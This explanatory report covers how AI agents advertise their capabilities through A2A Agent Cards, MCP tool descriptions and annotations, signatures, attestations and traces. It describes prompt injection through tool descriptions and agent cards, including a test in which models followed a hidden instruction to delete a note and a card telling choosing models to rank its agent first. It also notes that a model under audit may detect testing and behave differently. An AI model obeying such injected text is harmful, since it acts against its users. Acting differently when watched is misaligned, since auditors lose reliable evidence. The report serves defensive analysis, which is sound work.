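The Linux Foundation's *A2A Protocol Surpasses 150 Organizations, Lands in Major Cloud Platforms* (2026) mentions an extension that captures cryptographic evidence of a user's consent to a purchase. This is the closest thing to a confirmation gate, but it covers only purchases and belongs to UCP, a separate commerce protocol. None of these extensions declares an agent's sandbox, approval rules or resistance to prompt injection. Companies don't have to register extensions, so some may have private ones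 that declare these things, but there is no sign of one in general use.

### From Google to a foundation

Google released A2A in April 2025. The Linux Foundation (2025), a non-profit that looks after open-source projects, took it over that June, with Amazon Web Services, Cisco, Google, Microsoft, Salesforce, SAP and ServiceNow as founding members. IBM merged its rival Agent Communication Protocol into A2A in August.

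Version 0.3 of the A2A specification, released in July 2025, renamed the card's file from `agent.json` to `agent-card.json` and added signatures. Version 1.0, finalised on 12 March 2026, replaced the card's single address with an ordered list of interfaces, so older programs can't read a new card without help. An agent can offer both versions by listing each as a separate interface. The official JavaScript toolkit reached 1.0 in July 2026, four months after the specification.

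On 17 August 2026 the A2A project moved to the Agentic AI Foundation, which is hosted by the Linux Foundation and also manages MCP. A2A Protocol's *A New Chapter for A2A* (2026) announced the move ten days later. Because several competing companies now share control of the schema, neither Google nor any of its rivals can add a safety field alone.

### Agents, tools and the discovery problem

An A2A Agent Card describes an agent, which may use the tools that an MCP server describes. The IETF draft treats finding an Agent Card and finding an MCP server as the same problem. Like other IETF drafts, it is a working document, not a standard.

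| | A2A Agent Card | MCP server's tool list | IETF draft on agent discovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it covers | One agent | Each tool on one server | Agents, tools and services |
| What the client wants | To hand over a job | To call a function | To find something that can help |
| Where the client looks | Standard path, registry or its own settings | The server, once connected | Local file, fixed network name, standard path, or a search during the task |
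| Detail about actions | Skills in prose, with keywords and examples | A name, a description and the inputs each tool accepts | Enough to interact with what the client finds |
| Login | Methods listed in the card | Arranged with the server, outside the tool list | Not a card format |
| Status | Version 1.0, Agentic AI Foundation | Established standard, same foundation | Draft of July 2026 |

The MCP list describes actions more precisely than the A2A Agent Card. If the expense agent's finance tool were on an MCP server, the list might include `submit_claim`, with an amount, a currency and a cost centre, and also `change_bank_account`, so anyone reading it would see that the second action was possible. The Agent Card lists only the skill of filing a claim, even if the agent can call both tools. Its designers chose this opacity so that companies could cooperate without revealing how their agents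 work, but it means a client can't tell what else an agent can do.

### How many agents have a card?

Public cards are rare. Guirao Aguilera and colleagues probed 36.1 million internet domains in 2026 and found 310 valid, unique cards, about one for every 116,000 domains. As of September 2026, APIs.io, a directory of programming interfaces, listed 421 providers with a card on its page *A2A Agent Cards Across the API Economy*. It graded the cards against version 1.0 and found that those of 258 providers (61%) conformed. The two counts cover different populations, so the larger one isn't evidence of growth.

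The share that supports A2A is larger among well-known products, but still a minority. Six agents in the AI Agent Index, a fifth of the total, support it, and *Agent2Agent Protocol (A2A)* (Rijo, 2026) reports a similar share, five of 22 AI firms.

The Linux Foundation's own figure suggests much wider adoption, with over 150 organisations supporting A2A in April 2026, up from more than 50 a year earlier. But an organisation can support a standard without running any agents that use it. Public scans, on the other hand, miss a lot of real use, because companies have no reason to expose internal agents to the internet. According to the Agentic AI Foundation, Huawei uses A2A to connect Celia, the assistant in its phone operating system, with the agents inside apps. Google, Microsoft and Amazon have built A2A into their cloud platforms, where customers can run agents that no outside scan would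 reach.

Cloud platforms may also keep less of the card than the standard requires. Google Cloud's *AgentCard* page documents a version with only five fields: name, description, interfaces, version and skills. It omits three required fields and all six optional ones, including the login methods and the provider. A program that relied on this copy could find the expense agent and read its description, but would need the original card to learn how to log in or which company was responsible.

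## What changes when the documentation is read by a model?

Nearly all of a tool's documentation is meant for the model, which relies on it to decide what to do next. A developer can therefore change what an agent does by rewriting a tool's description, without touching the tool's code. By contrast, when a booking agent fetches an A2A Agent Card, only the free text is meant for the model.

### How a description reaches the model

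Suppose the employee's company connects the expense agent to an MCP server for its finance system. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), a page of the protocol's specification, defines the messages between the server and the client, which is the program that runs the agent. The whole exchange goes like this:

1. The client sends the server a `tools/list` request.
2. The server returns its tools. Each has a name, a schema that defines the inputs it accepts and, nearly always, a description.
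3. The client copies the names, descriptions and schemas into the model's context, along with the employee's request.
4. The model picks a tool and writes out the inputs.
5. The client may ask the employee for approval. It then sends the server a `tools/call` request.
6. The server runs the tool. The client adds the result to the context, and the model chooses its next step.

The entry for a tool that submits claims might look like this:

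```json
{
  "name": "submit_claim",
  "title": "Submit an expense claim",
  "description": "Submits a claim for one receipt. Use this when the user wants to be reimbursed. Amounts must be in euros.",
  "inputSchema": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "amount": { "type": "number" },
      "cost_centre": { "type": "string" }
    },
    "required": ["amount", "cost_centre"]
  },
  "annotations": { "readOnlyHint": false, "destructiveHint": false }
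}
```

The first sentence of the description documents the tool, and the second is an instruction about when to use it. The third does both. Without it, the model might enter 90 for a receipt of 90 Swiss francs, and the employee would get the wrong amount even though the tool worked correctly.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Docs to Descriptions*, define a tool as four parts:

tool = ⟨name, description, schema, implementation⟩

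The model sees the first three parts but not the implementation, the code that does the work. A programmer who doubts the documentation can read the code or try the function out, but a model given a poor description may overlook a useful tool or call the wrong one.

MCP's designers expect tool descriptions to guide the model. For tools that create something temporary, such as a shopping basket, the Tools page advises developers to state in the description when the basket expires, so that the model can take this into account before creating one.

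### Two descriptions become one

In 2023 OpenAI let outside companies connect their services to ChatGPT through plugins, which it has since retired. Each plugin had a manifest, a short file with one description for people and another for the model. In an example from OpenAI's *ChatGPT plugins*, people would read "Manages your TODOs!" and the model would read "An app for managing a user's TODOs". For every plugin a user had switched on, OpenAI copied the documentation into the conversation. A developer's forum post, *Where is the compact description of your plugin sourced from?*, quotes OpenAI's documentation, which describes the inserted message as "invisible to end users".

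Microsoft used the same two fields for its Copilot plugins, allowing 8,000 characters for the model's description and 100 for the one that people saw. It told developers not to put instructions to use their plugin in the longer description, which suggests it expected some to try. Someone in the forum thread gave the opposite advice, to "max out the descriptions", because they helped trigger the plugin.

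Later formats mostly dropped the separate text for people:

| Format | Text for people | Text for the model | Who usually writes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plugin manifest (2023) | A short description | A longer description and the documentation of the service | The plugin's maker |
| Function schema | None | Name, description and inputs of each function | The agent's developer |
| MCP tool | A title and icons | Name, description and inputs | The server's maker |
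| `SKILL.md` | The same file | A name and summary at first, and the rest when the agent needs it | Whoever made the skill |
| `AGENTS.md` | The same file | The whole file | The owner of a software project |

The developer who writes a function schema's description usually builds the agent too, so a misleading description mostly harms that developer. But the Model Context Protocol (MCP) lets an agent use tools that strangers have written. The tool description in MCP's schema is "human-readable" and also works like a "hint" to the model, so the same text has to serve both people and models.

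`AGENTS.md` and `SKILL.md` contain instructions rather than descriptions of functions. A coding agent reads `AGENTS.md` to learn, for example, how to build and test a project. A skill is a folder of instructions, and sometimes scripts, for a particular kind of task. Wang and colleagues explain that Anthropic's agents load only each skill's name and summary at the start, and read the full instructions once they decide to use the skill. The agent therefore relies on the summary to choose a skill, as it relies on a tool description to choose a tool. If the company wrote a skill for foreign receipts and summarised it as "Helps with finance", the expense agent might never open it.

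### What 10,831 servers got wrong

Wang and colleagues collected 10,831 MCP servers from five public sources in March 2025 and paired each tool's description with its code. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, compared the two and sorted the problems it found into categories. The result was 18 kinds of fault in four dimensions:

| Dimension | What a good description does | Most common fault | Cases |
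|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Matches what the code does | Wrong meaning for an input | 3,449 |
| Functionality | Explains what the tool is for and when to use it | A name that other tools share | 7,894 |
| Information completeness | Covers inputs, results and side effects | No description of the result | 3,093 |
| Conciseness | Leaves out what the model doesn't need | Irrelevant detail | 2,904 |

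The counts are rough, because Wang and colleagues do not report having people check the model's labels. The largest count is the least serious, because MCP requires tool names to be unique only within one server, so two developers can both call a tool `read_file` without breaking the rules. The Tools page recommends that clients that combine several servers tell the names apart, for example by adding a prefix.

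Less common faults matter more for safety. In 931 cases the code did something that the description did not mention, and in 773 the description omitted side effects. If `submit_claim` also emailed the employee's manager but its description left that out, the model could not warn the employee before the email was sent.

### Does better wording get a tool chosen?

To find out which of the four dimensions matters most, Wang and colleagues ran an ablation, an experiment that removes one component at a time. For ten types of server, they kept the code fixed and had a model write versions of each description that were good or poor on one dimension. GPT-4o-mini then chose a tool for each of 1,000 queries, in a new session each time. The queries ranged from "Read file." to a full account of a fault with the exact file path.

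| Dimension | Chosen when good | Chosen when poor | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Functionality | 17.8% | 6.2% | 11.6 |
| Accuracy | 15.9% | 7.1% | 8.8 |
| Information completeness | 14.3% | 8.4% | 5.9 |
| Conciseness | 10.6% | 9.1% | 1.5 |

The eight shares add up to 89%, so all eight versions probably competed for each query, in which case random choice would give each version 12.5%. Wang and colleagues report that even the difference for conciseness is statistically significant, but with 1,000 queries a gap of 1.5 points would arise by chance roughly a quarter of the time. The other three differences are too large to be likely by chance. The experiment also replaced every tool's name with a random code, so it didn't test the effect of shared names, the fault at the top of the list.

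A second experiment was closer to a real market. Wang and colleagues took ten groups of five existing servers that did the same job, such as managing a calendar. They rewrote one server's descriptions in each group to meet their standard and left the other four alone. The model chose the rewritten server 72% of the time on average, and between 65% and 81% in each group. Random choice would give 20%, so the increase is:

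(72 − 20) ÷ 20 = 260%

The 260% increase is an average, though the paper's conclusion presents it as a maximum. Wang and colleagues also assumed the starting point rather than measuring how often the model chose the same server before the rewrite. If the model had already chosen that server for 40% of the queries, the increase would be 80%. The result is for one small model, which newer ones have long overtaken.

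*Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs are Unreliable* (2025) found larger effects with different models. Some edits to a tool's description made GPT-4.1 and the small open model Qwen2.5-7B use the tool up to ten times as often. Most of the models tested were small, and the tenfold increase was the largest from many edits, so it can't be compared directly with an average of 72%. Both studies still found that developers can greatly increase a tool's use by changing only its description.

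That use does not necessarily benefit anyone else. In the market experiment, all five servers did the same job, so the user gained nothing when the model chose one over another. If all five developers rewrote their descriptions, their average share would be 20% again.

### What the employee needs to know

A developer who wants a tool to be popular should explain what it is for and when to use it. Someone deciding whether to allow the tool needs to know what it can change, whether they can undo those changes and where their data goes. Wang and colleagues count side effects as part of a complete description, but completeness produced about half as much gain as functionality. They did not test side effects separately, or whether a frank sentence such as "You cannot withdraw a claim after submitting it" makes a model less likely to choose a tool. If it does, competition between tools will discourage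 developers from including such sentences.

Few tool descriptions contain warnings. *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions* (2026) examined 1,856 tools, all of which had a description. It rated 7% of those descriptions as security-aware, and under 2% of the descriptions of individual inputs.

The employee may not see the description. The specification recommends that clients make clear which tools the model can use and show the inputs before calling a tool, but it does not mention showing the description at that point. She might see only `submit_claim`, an amount, a cost centre and two buttons, which is enough to catch a mistyped amount. But if the description also contained the sentence "Always prefer this tool to `save_draft`", the agent would submit claims that she expected it to save for later, and nothing on her screen would explain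 why.

Printing the full tool descriptions in every prompt would not help a user much. *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains* (2026) sampled servers from MCP's official registry and found a median of eight tools per server and a maximum of 300. A user who connects several servers would have to read dozens of descriptions written for a model. A short statement of risks, in a fixed form that a client could display, would help more.

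### Annotations, and whether to trust them

MCP has something like this. In March 2025 it added annotations, optional labels that describe a tool's behaviour to the client. Apart from a display title, there are four:

| Annotation | Meaning when true | Assumed when missing | What a client could do |
|---|---|---|---|
| `readOnlyHint` | The tool changes nothing | False | Skip the approval prompt |
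| `destructiveHint` | The tool may destroy or overwrite, and not only add | True | Show a warning first |
| `idempotentHint` | Repeating a call with the same inputs has no further effect | False | Retry after a failure |
| `openWorldHint` | The tool may deal with outside parties | True | Treat the result as possibly hostile |

The defaults are cautious, so a client should treat a tool without annotations as potentially destructive. Annotations are only hints, and the specification requires clients to treat them as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server.

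In a blog post, MCP's maintainers recount that Justin Spahr-Summers, one of the protocol's creators, asked during the original review what use a client could make of an annotation it can't trust (Model Context Protocol, 2026). They answer that it depends on the server. A company can base its rules on annotations from servers it runs itself, but should treat a stranger's annotations as information at best. They add that, in practice, most clients trust any server the user has installed.

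In the random draw from the registry, 58.8% of 2,766 tools had no annotations. Each server annotated either all of its tools (72 servers) or none (122), which suggests that developers make the decision once for the whole server. In the study of security-aware descriptions, 325 of 1,856 tools (about 18%) had annotations. *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail* (Trofimov and Novikov, 2026) counted 98,291 tools on remote servers in the registry and found annotations in wide use. The three studies sampled different servers, so their results don't contradict each other.

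Wrong annotations are harder to count. Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026) come closest to a count in *When Neither Side Confirms*. They sampled 1,000 code repositories from the registry and had two language models classify the tools, and two people checked 60 of them. They call a tool destructive if it can irreversibly delete or overwrite data, send messages, move money or run arbitrary commands. They calculated that if every client asked for approval unless a tool's annotations marked it as safe, about 5% of destructive tools would still run without approval, because their annotations declare them read-only or non-destructive. Including the tools that their automated search missed raises the figure to at least 10.6%.

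Some of those labels may be honest. The schema contrasts destructive changes with changes that only add something, and `submit_claim` only adds a claim. Its developer could reasonably set `destructiveHint` to false, as in the example above, even though the company pays out money as a result. Yao and colleagues would count the same tool as destructive.

The labels also omit much of what a careful client needs to know, and they are almost useless for property 7, stopping and undoing. Suppose the connection drops just after the expense agent submits a claim. If the agent submits it again, the company may pay twice, and if it doesn't, the employee may get nothing. `idempotentHint` can indicate that a second attempt is harmless, but none of the four labels indicates how to check whether the first attempt worked or how to withdraw it. Trofimov and Novikov list eight such failures and conclude that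 the annotations cannot fully express what a client needs to prevent any of them.

The employee is unlikely to see the annotations either. According to the maintainers, no MCP client showed them in its approval prompts as of March 2026. Several companies, including GitHub and OpenAI, have proposed new labels, such as labels for sensitive data. The maintainers counted five open proposals in March, and the MCP page on the group that reviews them lists six. One of the group's tests for a new label is whether any client would behave differently because of it.

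### Hostile descriptions

A tool description can contain an attacker's instructions. This is a form of prompt injection in which the text arrives in the agent's own documentation instead of in an email or on a web page. A client can ignore annotations from a server it doesn't trust, but it can't hide a tool's description from the model without making the tool useless. A `SKILL.md` or `AGENTS.md` from a stranger can contain such instructions too. A harmless description can also change after the user has approved it.

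Some dangers come from a combination of tools, and reading each description alone would not reveal them. The maintainers draw on Willison's point that an attacker can steal data from an agent that has access to private data, reads untrusted content and can send information out. The expense agent meets all three conditions if it can send mail as well as read it, even if its tools come from three servers with accurate descriptions. The maintainers therefore advise developers to rely on firm controls, such as sandboxes and limits on network access, whenever they need a guarantee.

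Approval by a person is the other main defence, but most clients don't require it by default. Yao and colleagues traced the default behaviour of 41 open-source clients and toolkits for building agents. Seven ask the user before ordinary MCP calls, and 32 have no approval step. OpenAI's Codex CLI uses the tool's annotations to decide, and another client leaves the decision to a language model. In the other 39, marking a tool as destructive made no difference. Enforced approval is somewhat more common in applications people use directly. Among the open-source ones, 61% of the pairings of an application with a destructive tool have no enforced approval. The figure falls to about 48% when seven closed-source applications, such as Claude Code and Cursor, are included.

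Servers rarely make up for this. Yao and colleagues estimate that 90% of destructive tools have no confirmation step of their own. One developer explains that their server skips confirmation because clients already check destructive calls. Several toolkits leave the check to whoever builds the application.

Some servers run a tool only if the request includes an input such as `confirm=true`, but the schema documents this input, so the model can supply it by itself. Yao and colleagues tested five inexpensive models on a small notes server, with an instruction to delete an extra note hidden in the list of titles. Even when the hidden text did not mention the confirmation input, the models supplied it and deleted the note in 127 of 169 attempts. When the server's only protection was an annotation marking the tool as destructive, all 180 attempts succeeded. The choice of model matters a great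 deal, since one of the five, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, never tried to delete the extra note. More expensive models might also do better.

If clients followed the cautious defaults and asked the user about every tool not marked as safe, they would cover nearly all the destructive tools that the automated search found. They would also ask unnecessarily far more often. In the open-source applications, the share of calls that prompt the user would rise from about a third to 83% among tools that the search wrongly flagged as destructive. Developers could lower that share by annotating their harmless tools correctly. According to the maintainers, however, many people who build autonomous agents see approval prompts as friction and prefer to rely on a sandbox.

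## How can anyone check that a machine-readable card is true?

Anyone can publish an A2A Agent Card, and a client's model may choose an agent based on that text alone. Before the booking agent hands over the employee's train ticket, its makers would want to know who published the expense agent's card, whether anyone has altered it, and whether its claims are true. A digital signature can show who published the card and whether it has changed, but not whether the agent reads receipts correctly.

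A claim is self-declared if the agent's own provider makes it, and attested if an identified third party has confirmed it. Everything on a standard A2A Agent Card is self-declared, even if the card is signed, because the provider does the signing.

### How a card gets its signature

Signing uses a pair of keys. The provider keeps the private key secret and publishes the other one. Only the private key can produce the signature, but anyone with the public key can check it. A2A Protocol's specification makes signing optional and sets out the steps. For the expense agent they would be:

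1. The provider's software takes the card without its `signatures` field and drops empty optional fields that nobody set.
2. It rewrites the rest as canonical JSON, with the fields in alphabetical order and no unnecessary spaces. A card that lists `version` before `name` and one that lists them the other way round then become the same string of characters.
3. It writes a short header with the signing method, an ID for the key and, if the provider likes, a web address for the public key.
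4. It encodes the header and the card, joins them and signs the result with the private key. The format is JSON Web Signature, an existing internet standard.
5. It adds the header and the signature to the card.

The booking agent's software repeats steps 1 and 2 on the card it received, gets the public key and checks the signature. If someone has changed one character of the expense agent's address, the check fails.

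The web's encryption protects a file on its way from a server to a client. But if the booking agent gets the card from a registry, encryption only shows that the file came from the registry. A signature stays attached to the card wherever it is copied.

### Whose key is it?

An impostor can also write a card under the name "Expense Agent", sign it with his own key and put that key's address in the header. If the client fetches whatever key the card points to, the signature will be valid. The client needs to have the right key in advance, or at least check that the key's address belongs to the company it expects. The specification allows clients to keep a store of trusted keys. In an example in the documentation for AG2, a toolkit for building agents, the signer gives no key address and the client uses a key it already holds.

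A client with a trusted key can detect what Ghumare calls shadowing, in which an attacker copies a trusted card and changes only the address. He considers checking signatures the most valuable security step a developer can take, because "an unverified card is a URL a stranger chose for you". He stresses that a client must decide separately whether to give work to the organisation behind the key.

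Even the right procedure fails if the private key is not secret. Lumar's *A2A agent card*, a page on a commercial checking tool, describes a test for cards signed with example keys from published standards. The private keys in those examples are public, so anyone could produce the signature.

Copying causes two other problems. The signature's required header has no date, so a card for an old version of the expense agent still passes until the provider withdraws the key. The signature also covers the whole card, so a shortened copy such as Google Cloud's five-field version can't pass. Another of the company's programming interfaces does have a field for signatures, which Google's *Class A2aV1AgentCardSignature* describes. IETF's *Agent-SD-JWT* (2026), a draft that expires on 1 September 2026, would let a provider reveal some parts of a signed card and withhold others. The provider would sign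 a fingerprint of each claim, so that readers could still check the claims it reveals.

More elaborate schemes also concentrate on identity. *A Scalable Trust Discovery Architecture for the Internet of Agents* (Zhang, Yao and colleagues, 2026), written by researchers at China's internet registry, Alibaba and elsewhere, proposes a hierarchy of agent registries modelled on the internet's domain name system, with three levels of authentication. The basic level checks an agent's certificates. The enhanced level also checks a public log, which would expose a certificate that someone had quietly replaced, and the advanced level checks that the certificate belongs to the agent's domain. The registry can publish the results in a "trust card". The prototype took 58 milliseconds on average to register an agent and 25 to find one. But all the checks are about who the agent is, so an agent that misreads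 every receipt could still pass the advanced level.

### What 310 public cards contained

Guirao Aguilera and colleagues also point out that a provider can correctly sign a card that contains false claims or text meant to influence the client's model. They sort such manipulation into ten kinds. Some kinds bias the choice of agent, others misstate what the agent does, and others hide the manipulation from checking software.

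To see how common this is, they examined the 310 cards from their scan of 36.1 million domains, taken from the March 2026 archive of Common Crawl, which copies much of the public web. Two people separately read every card and labelled it benign, suspicious or malicious. They agreed on 300 of the 310 cards, or 96.8%, though chance alone would have produced about 84% agreement because most cards were obviously benign. All ten disagreements were between benign and suspicious, and the two settled them by discussion. The final count was 282 benign, 27 suspicious and one malicious.

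The example they discuss at length is a card for an agent that analyses cryptocurrencies. Its description includes, amid ordinary marketing copy, an instruction to put that agent first when recommending similar tools. A person might skim past this as advertising, but a model choosing between agents might follow it.

About 9% of the cards were at least suspicious and 0.3% were malicious, which is some reassurance that open manipulation is uncommon. But the annotators judged only the text of the cards and did not test any agent. A fraudster's card with a plain, sensible description would count as benign, as would an honest company's card for an agent that doesn't work.

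A search of registered domains can miss companies' internal agents and cards on subdomains. It would have missed the expense agent at `expenses.example.com`. Guirao Aguilera and colleagues also kept only cards with all eight required fields of version 1.0, which probably excluded working cards in the older format.

### Can a model spot a dishonest card?

A client can't have two people read every card, so Guirao Aguilera and colleagues tried using a model as the judge. The judge has no tools or memory and is separate from the model that chooses the agent, so a card that manipulates the judge can only affect its verdict. They gave nine models the same instructions and compared their verdicts with the human labels. In this table, "untrusted" covers the 27 suspicious cards and the malicious one. Kappa measures agreement with the human labels across all three categories, where 0 is the agreement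 expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

| Judge | Untrusted cards caught, of 28 | Benign cards flagged, of 282 | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 25 (89.3%) | 14 (5.0%) | 0.718 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 23 (82.1%) | 2 (0.7%) | 0.463 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 24 (85.7%) | 48 (17.0%) | 0.394 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 27 (96.4%) | 73 (25.9%) | 0.329 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 28 (100%) | 80 (28.4%) | 0.292 |
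| Mistral Nemo | 27 (96.4%) | 42 (14.9%) | 0.255 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 28 (100%) | 129 (45.7%) | 0.162 |
| Llama 3.1 | 27 (96.4%) | 124 (44.0%) | 0.088 |
| Phi-4 | 28 (100%) | 131 (46.5%) | 0.088 |

The judges that caught every untrusted card also flagged 28% to 47% of the benign ones. Phi-4 would reject an expense agent's honest card nearly half the time.

GPT-5.5 agreed most with the annotators overall, but it isn't clearly the best choice for a client that only needs to decide whether to trust a card. On that question, GPT-5.5 made 17 mistakes and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a small and cheap model, made seven. Gemini's kappa is lower because it apparently labelled about 20 suspicious cards malicious, which makes no difference to a client that rejects both suspicious and malicious cards. With only 28 untrusted cards, small differences in recall mean little, because catching 25 of 28 is consistent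 with a true rate between about 72% and 98%.

To get more cases, Guirao Aguilera and colleagues took 60 benign cards and made ten manipulated versions of each, one for each kind of manipulation on their list. GPT-5.5 caught 97.0% of the 600 manipulated cards and wrongly flagged one of the 60 originals. A model wrote another 260 cards from scratch, and the judges' recall on these ranged from 25.8% for Mistral Nemo to 92.3% for GPT-5.5. These tests did not include an adaptive attacker, who would rewrite a card until the judge accepted it.

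Software like this can help filter out manipulative text. But the judge, like the annotators, reads only the card, so a false claim in neutral language looks the same as a true one.

### Why honest providers might give up

In 1970 the economist George Akerlof described how a market can fail when sellers know more than buyers. People who buy used cars can't tell a good car from a bad one (a "lemon"), so they will pay only an average price. Owners of good cars then keep them, the average quality falls, and so does the price. Mittal (2026) argues in *Capability Advertisement as a Market for Lemons* that agents face the same problem when they advertise their skills to each other.

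Suppose two companies offer expense agents with identical cards. One agent gets 92% of claims right and the other 55%, the values Mittal uses in a simulation. If half the agents on offer are of each type, a client that knows only this will expect:

0.5 × 92% + 0.5 × 55% = 73.5%

It will treat both agents as 73.5% reliable, so the better one gets no more work or money. Its provider can save money by skipping careful testing and using a weaker model, without losing anything. If every provider reasons this way, all the agents end up 55% reliable. Mittal proves that under his assumptions no card could distinguish the two types, because the worse provider can copy any wording that works.

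The damage grows when agents delegate to other agents. If three agents in a chain are each right 85% of the time and their errors are independent, the final result is right about 61% of the time.

The proof assumes that clients reward agents they believe to be reliable, that claims are free to make and nobody checks them, and that providers know how good their agents are and act in their own financial interest. The assumption that nobody checks is the most doubtful. A company that buys an expense agent will notice wrong claims within weeks and can cancel the contract, and nothing in A2A prevents a client from recording which agents did well. The argument best fits one-off dealings between strangers, and there are few public cards through which strangers could deal. The scan of 310 cards can't settle the matter, since it would count an unreliable agent's card as benign.

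Mittal stresses that many false claims are honest mistakes, because models are poor judges of their own ability, but his proof assumes that each provider knows whether its agent is good. Penalties for false claims discourage a provider that knows its claims are false, but not one that believes its own card.

### Tests, attestations and reputation

Mittal proposes to add information above MCP and A2A and leave both protocols unchanged. A provider would replace "I can do this" with a specific claim, such as 91% reliability on a named test of a stated size and date, for one version of the agent, valid for 30 days. Clients would have three ways to check it:

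- A challenge is a task whose answer the client already knows. The booking agent could send a receipt for 410 euros and see whether a draft claim for 410 comes back.
- An attestation is a signed statement from an independent party that has tested the agent, so that each client doesn't have to repeat the work.
- A reputation record collects the results of past jobs. When the provider announces a new version, the old evidence expires.

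The checks work if passing them costs a bad provider more than it gains from the false claim, and if they are cheap enough for good providers to bother with. In Mittal's simulation the gain is 0.37, the difference between a reliability of 0.92 and one of 0.55. When faking a pass costs 1.5 times that gain, 58% of providers invest in reliability and clients get close to 92% reliability. Without the checks, reliability falls to 55%. Mittal says that he has no measurements of a live system and that the simulation can show only that the mechanism behaves as the proofs predict. He chose the reliabilities and costs, and the program assumes that somebody always knows the right answer.

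An attester could also be dishonest, so Mittal wants attestations to include the test, its random settings and the full transcript, which would let others rerun it. They would also go into a public log that nobody can edit without being detected. Attesters could deposit money that they lose if an audit finds inflated results. A client can also compare an attester's figures with its own experience or, if it trusts no attester, set its own challenges, though this takes more work.

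He acknowledges several remaining weaknesses. A provider and an attester can profit from colluding until clients notice. A log exposes invented results but not a test that uses only easy cases. Bad providers can return under new names, and established providers may keep out newcomers. If a task has no checkable answer, clients have to rely on the attester's word.

### AgentFacts

A client's software needs attestations in a form it can read. *Beyond DNS* (Raskar, Chari and colleagues, 2025) describes one such form, AgentFacts, developed in MIT's NANDA project and published in July 2025. An AgentFacts file can include everything on an A2A Agent Card, and adds claims signed by a third party. It uses verifiable credentials, a web standard for signed statements that software can check without contacting the issuer.

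For the expense agent, an accounting firm might test version 2.3.0 on a set of receipts and sign a credential with the result. The booking agent's software would go through these steps:

1. It looks the agent up in a central index, whose entry is at most 120 bytes long and contains little more than addresses.
2. It fetches the AgentFacts file from the provider, or from a third party if the booking agent's owner doesn't want the provider to know who is asking.
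3. It checks the firm's signature, and that the firm is on its own list of accepted issuers. For a financial agent it might insist on two independent audits.
4. It checks the expiry date and the issuer's list of revoked credentials. If the firm has discovered a mistake in its test, it can withdraw the credential there.

Each industry or region could have its own issuers and recognise issuers from other industries or regions. Raskar and colleagues want some credentials to expire within five minutes and revocation to take less than a second. These are design targets, and the paper reports no tests of them.

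The sample file in the paper shows how easily a provider can put its own claims in a format meant for third-party ones. It describes a Salesforce translation agent with certification level "verified", but Salesforce itself issued the certificate, which lasts a year. The file also gives a performance score of 4.8 without a scale, and identifies the auditor only as "Capabilities Auditor v2.1", which could be a company or a program. The file is only an illustration, but a client that checked the signature and dates without checking the list of accepted issuers would treat the provider's claims about itself as an audit.

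### Which of the twelve properties could anyone attest?

A program can check some claims in a few seconds. It can test the login method on the expense agent's card by sending a request without a token, which the agent should refuse, and then one with a valid token, which it should accept. Other claims need an auditor with access to the system, and for some properties an attestation can cover only part of what the employee wants to know.

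| Property | What somebody could confirm | What would remain a promise |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Responsible party | The publisher controls the domain and the company exists | Someone will deal with a complaint |
| 2. Components and versions | The model and a hash of the prompt on the day of the audit | The provider has changed neither since |
| 3. Possible actions | The tools that the scaffold offers | What the agent might do by clicking in a browser |
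| 4. Permissions and credentials | The login method, and the access that the mail server grants | The agent uses its access only for claims |
| 5. Confirmation gates | The software blocks a test claim until someone approves it | The model will ask, if the decision is left to the model |
| 6. Containment | A program in the sandbox can't reach a blocked site | There is no way out that nobody has tried |
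| 7. Stopping and undoing | A tester can stop a batch and withdraw a test claim | Withdrawal will work on other finance websites |
| 8. Memory and data | What the agent has stored, and for how long | The provider has no other copy |
| 9. Prompt injection | The success rate of particular attacks | Resistance to new attacks |
| 10. Errors and overreach | The error rate on a named set of receipts | The rate on this employee's receipts |
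| 11. Monitoring and logging | The log matches what happened in a test run | Someone reads the logs |
| 12. Incidents and limits | The details of each listed incident | The list is complete |

Attestation is strongest for settings that ordinary software enforces, such as an approval rule in a gateway, because the software applies them the same way each time. Where the model decides, an auditor can only sample its behaviour, and needs many samples to detect rare errors. To show with 95% confidence that the expense agent gets fewer than 1% of amounts wrong, an auditor would need to test 299 representative receipts and find no errors. A provider that recognised the auditor's receipts could send them to a better model. The model may also infer that it is being tested, as GPT-6 Astra often did, and behave differently.

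Issuers of this kind of attestation are hard to find. Raskar and colleagues suggest companies, industry groups and certification authorities as issuers but name none in operation, and Mittal leaves even the file format to future work. The registries that Zhang and colleagues propose would certify identity, as certificate authorities already do for websites. The directory APIs.io grades cards on whether they follow the schema. Some companies may offer more than this privately.

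The closest thing to a public check on an agent's behaviour is outside testing of models, such as the UK AI Security Institute's exercises with Astra. The results are in reports written for people and describe one model under particular conditions, so the booking agent's software couldn't look them up before sending the ticket. For now, a company that wants more than the provider's word will usually have to run its own tests on the agent and record how it performs.

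## What do runtime traces record that a card cannot?

A card for the expense agent might state that the agent asks before it submits a claim. But an accounts department that wants to know where the amount in a 4,100-euro claim came from needs a record of what the agent did in that run. Software has to make this record during the run, because the agent may behave differently if run again on the same receipt.

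A trace is a record made up of spans, each covering one operation, such as a call to the model. A span has a start time, an end time and usually a link to the larger operation it belongs to, so the spans form a tree. Each span also has attributes, which are pairs of a name and a value, such as `gen_ai.tool.name` and `submit_claim`. Engineers used traces to find slow or failing parts of software long before AI agents existed.

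### What OpenTelemetry records by default

OpenTelemetry is an open-source project whose formats many companies use to collect data about running software. Its conventions for generative AI standardize the names of spans and attributes so that one company's software can read traces from another company's agent. *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* defines the span for running an agent, and *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* defines the spans for calling a model and executing a tool.

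| Span | What it covers | Normally recorded, if available | Recorded only on request |
|---|---|---|---|
| `invoke_agent` | One run of the agent | The agent's name, ID and version, the conversation's ID, the provider | System prompt, messages, definitions of all the tools |
| `chat` | One call to the model | The model requested, the model that answered, token counts, settings, why the model stopped | System prompt, messages, definitions of all the tools |
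| `execute_tool` | One use of a tool | The tool's name, description and type, an ID for the call | The inputs to the tool and its result |

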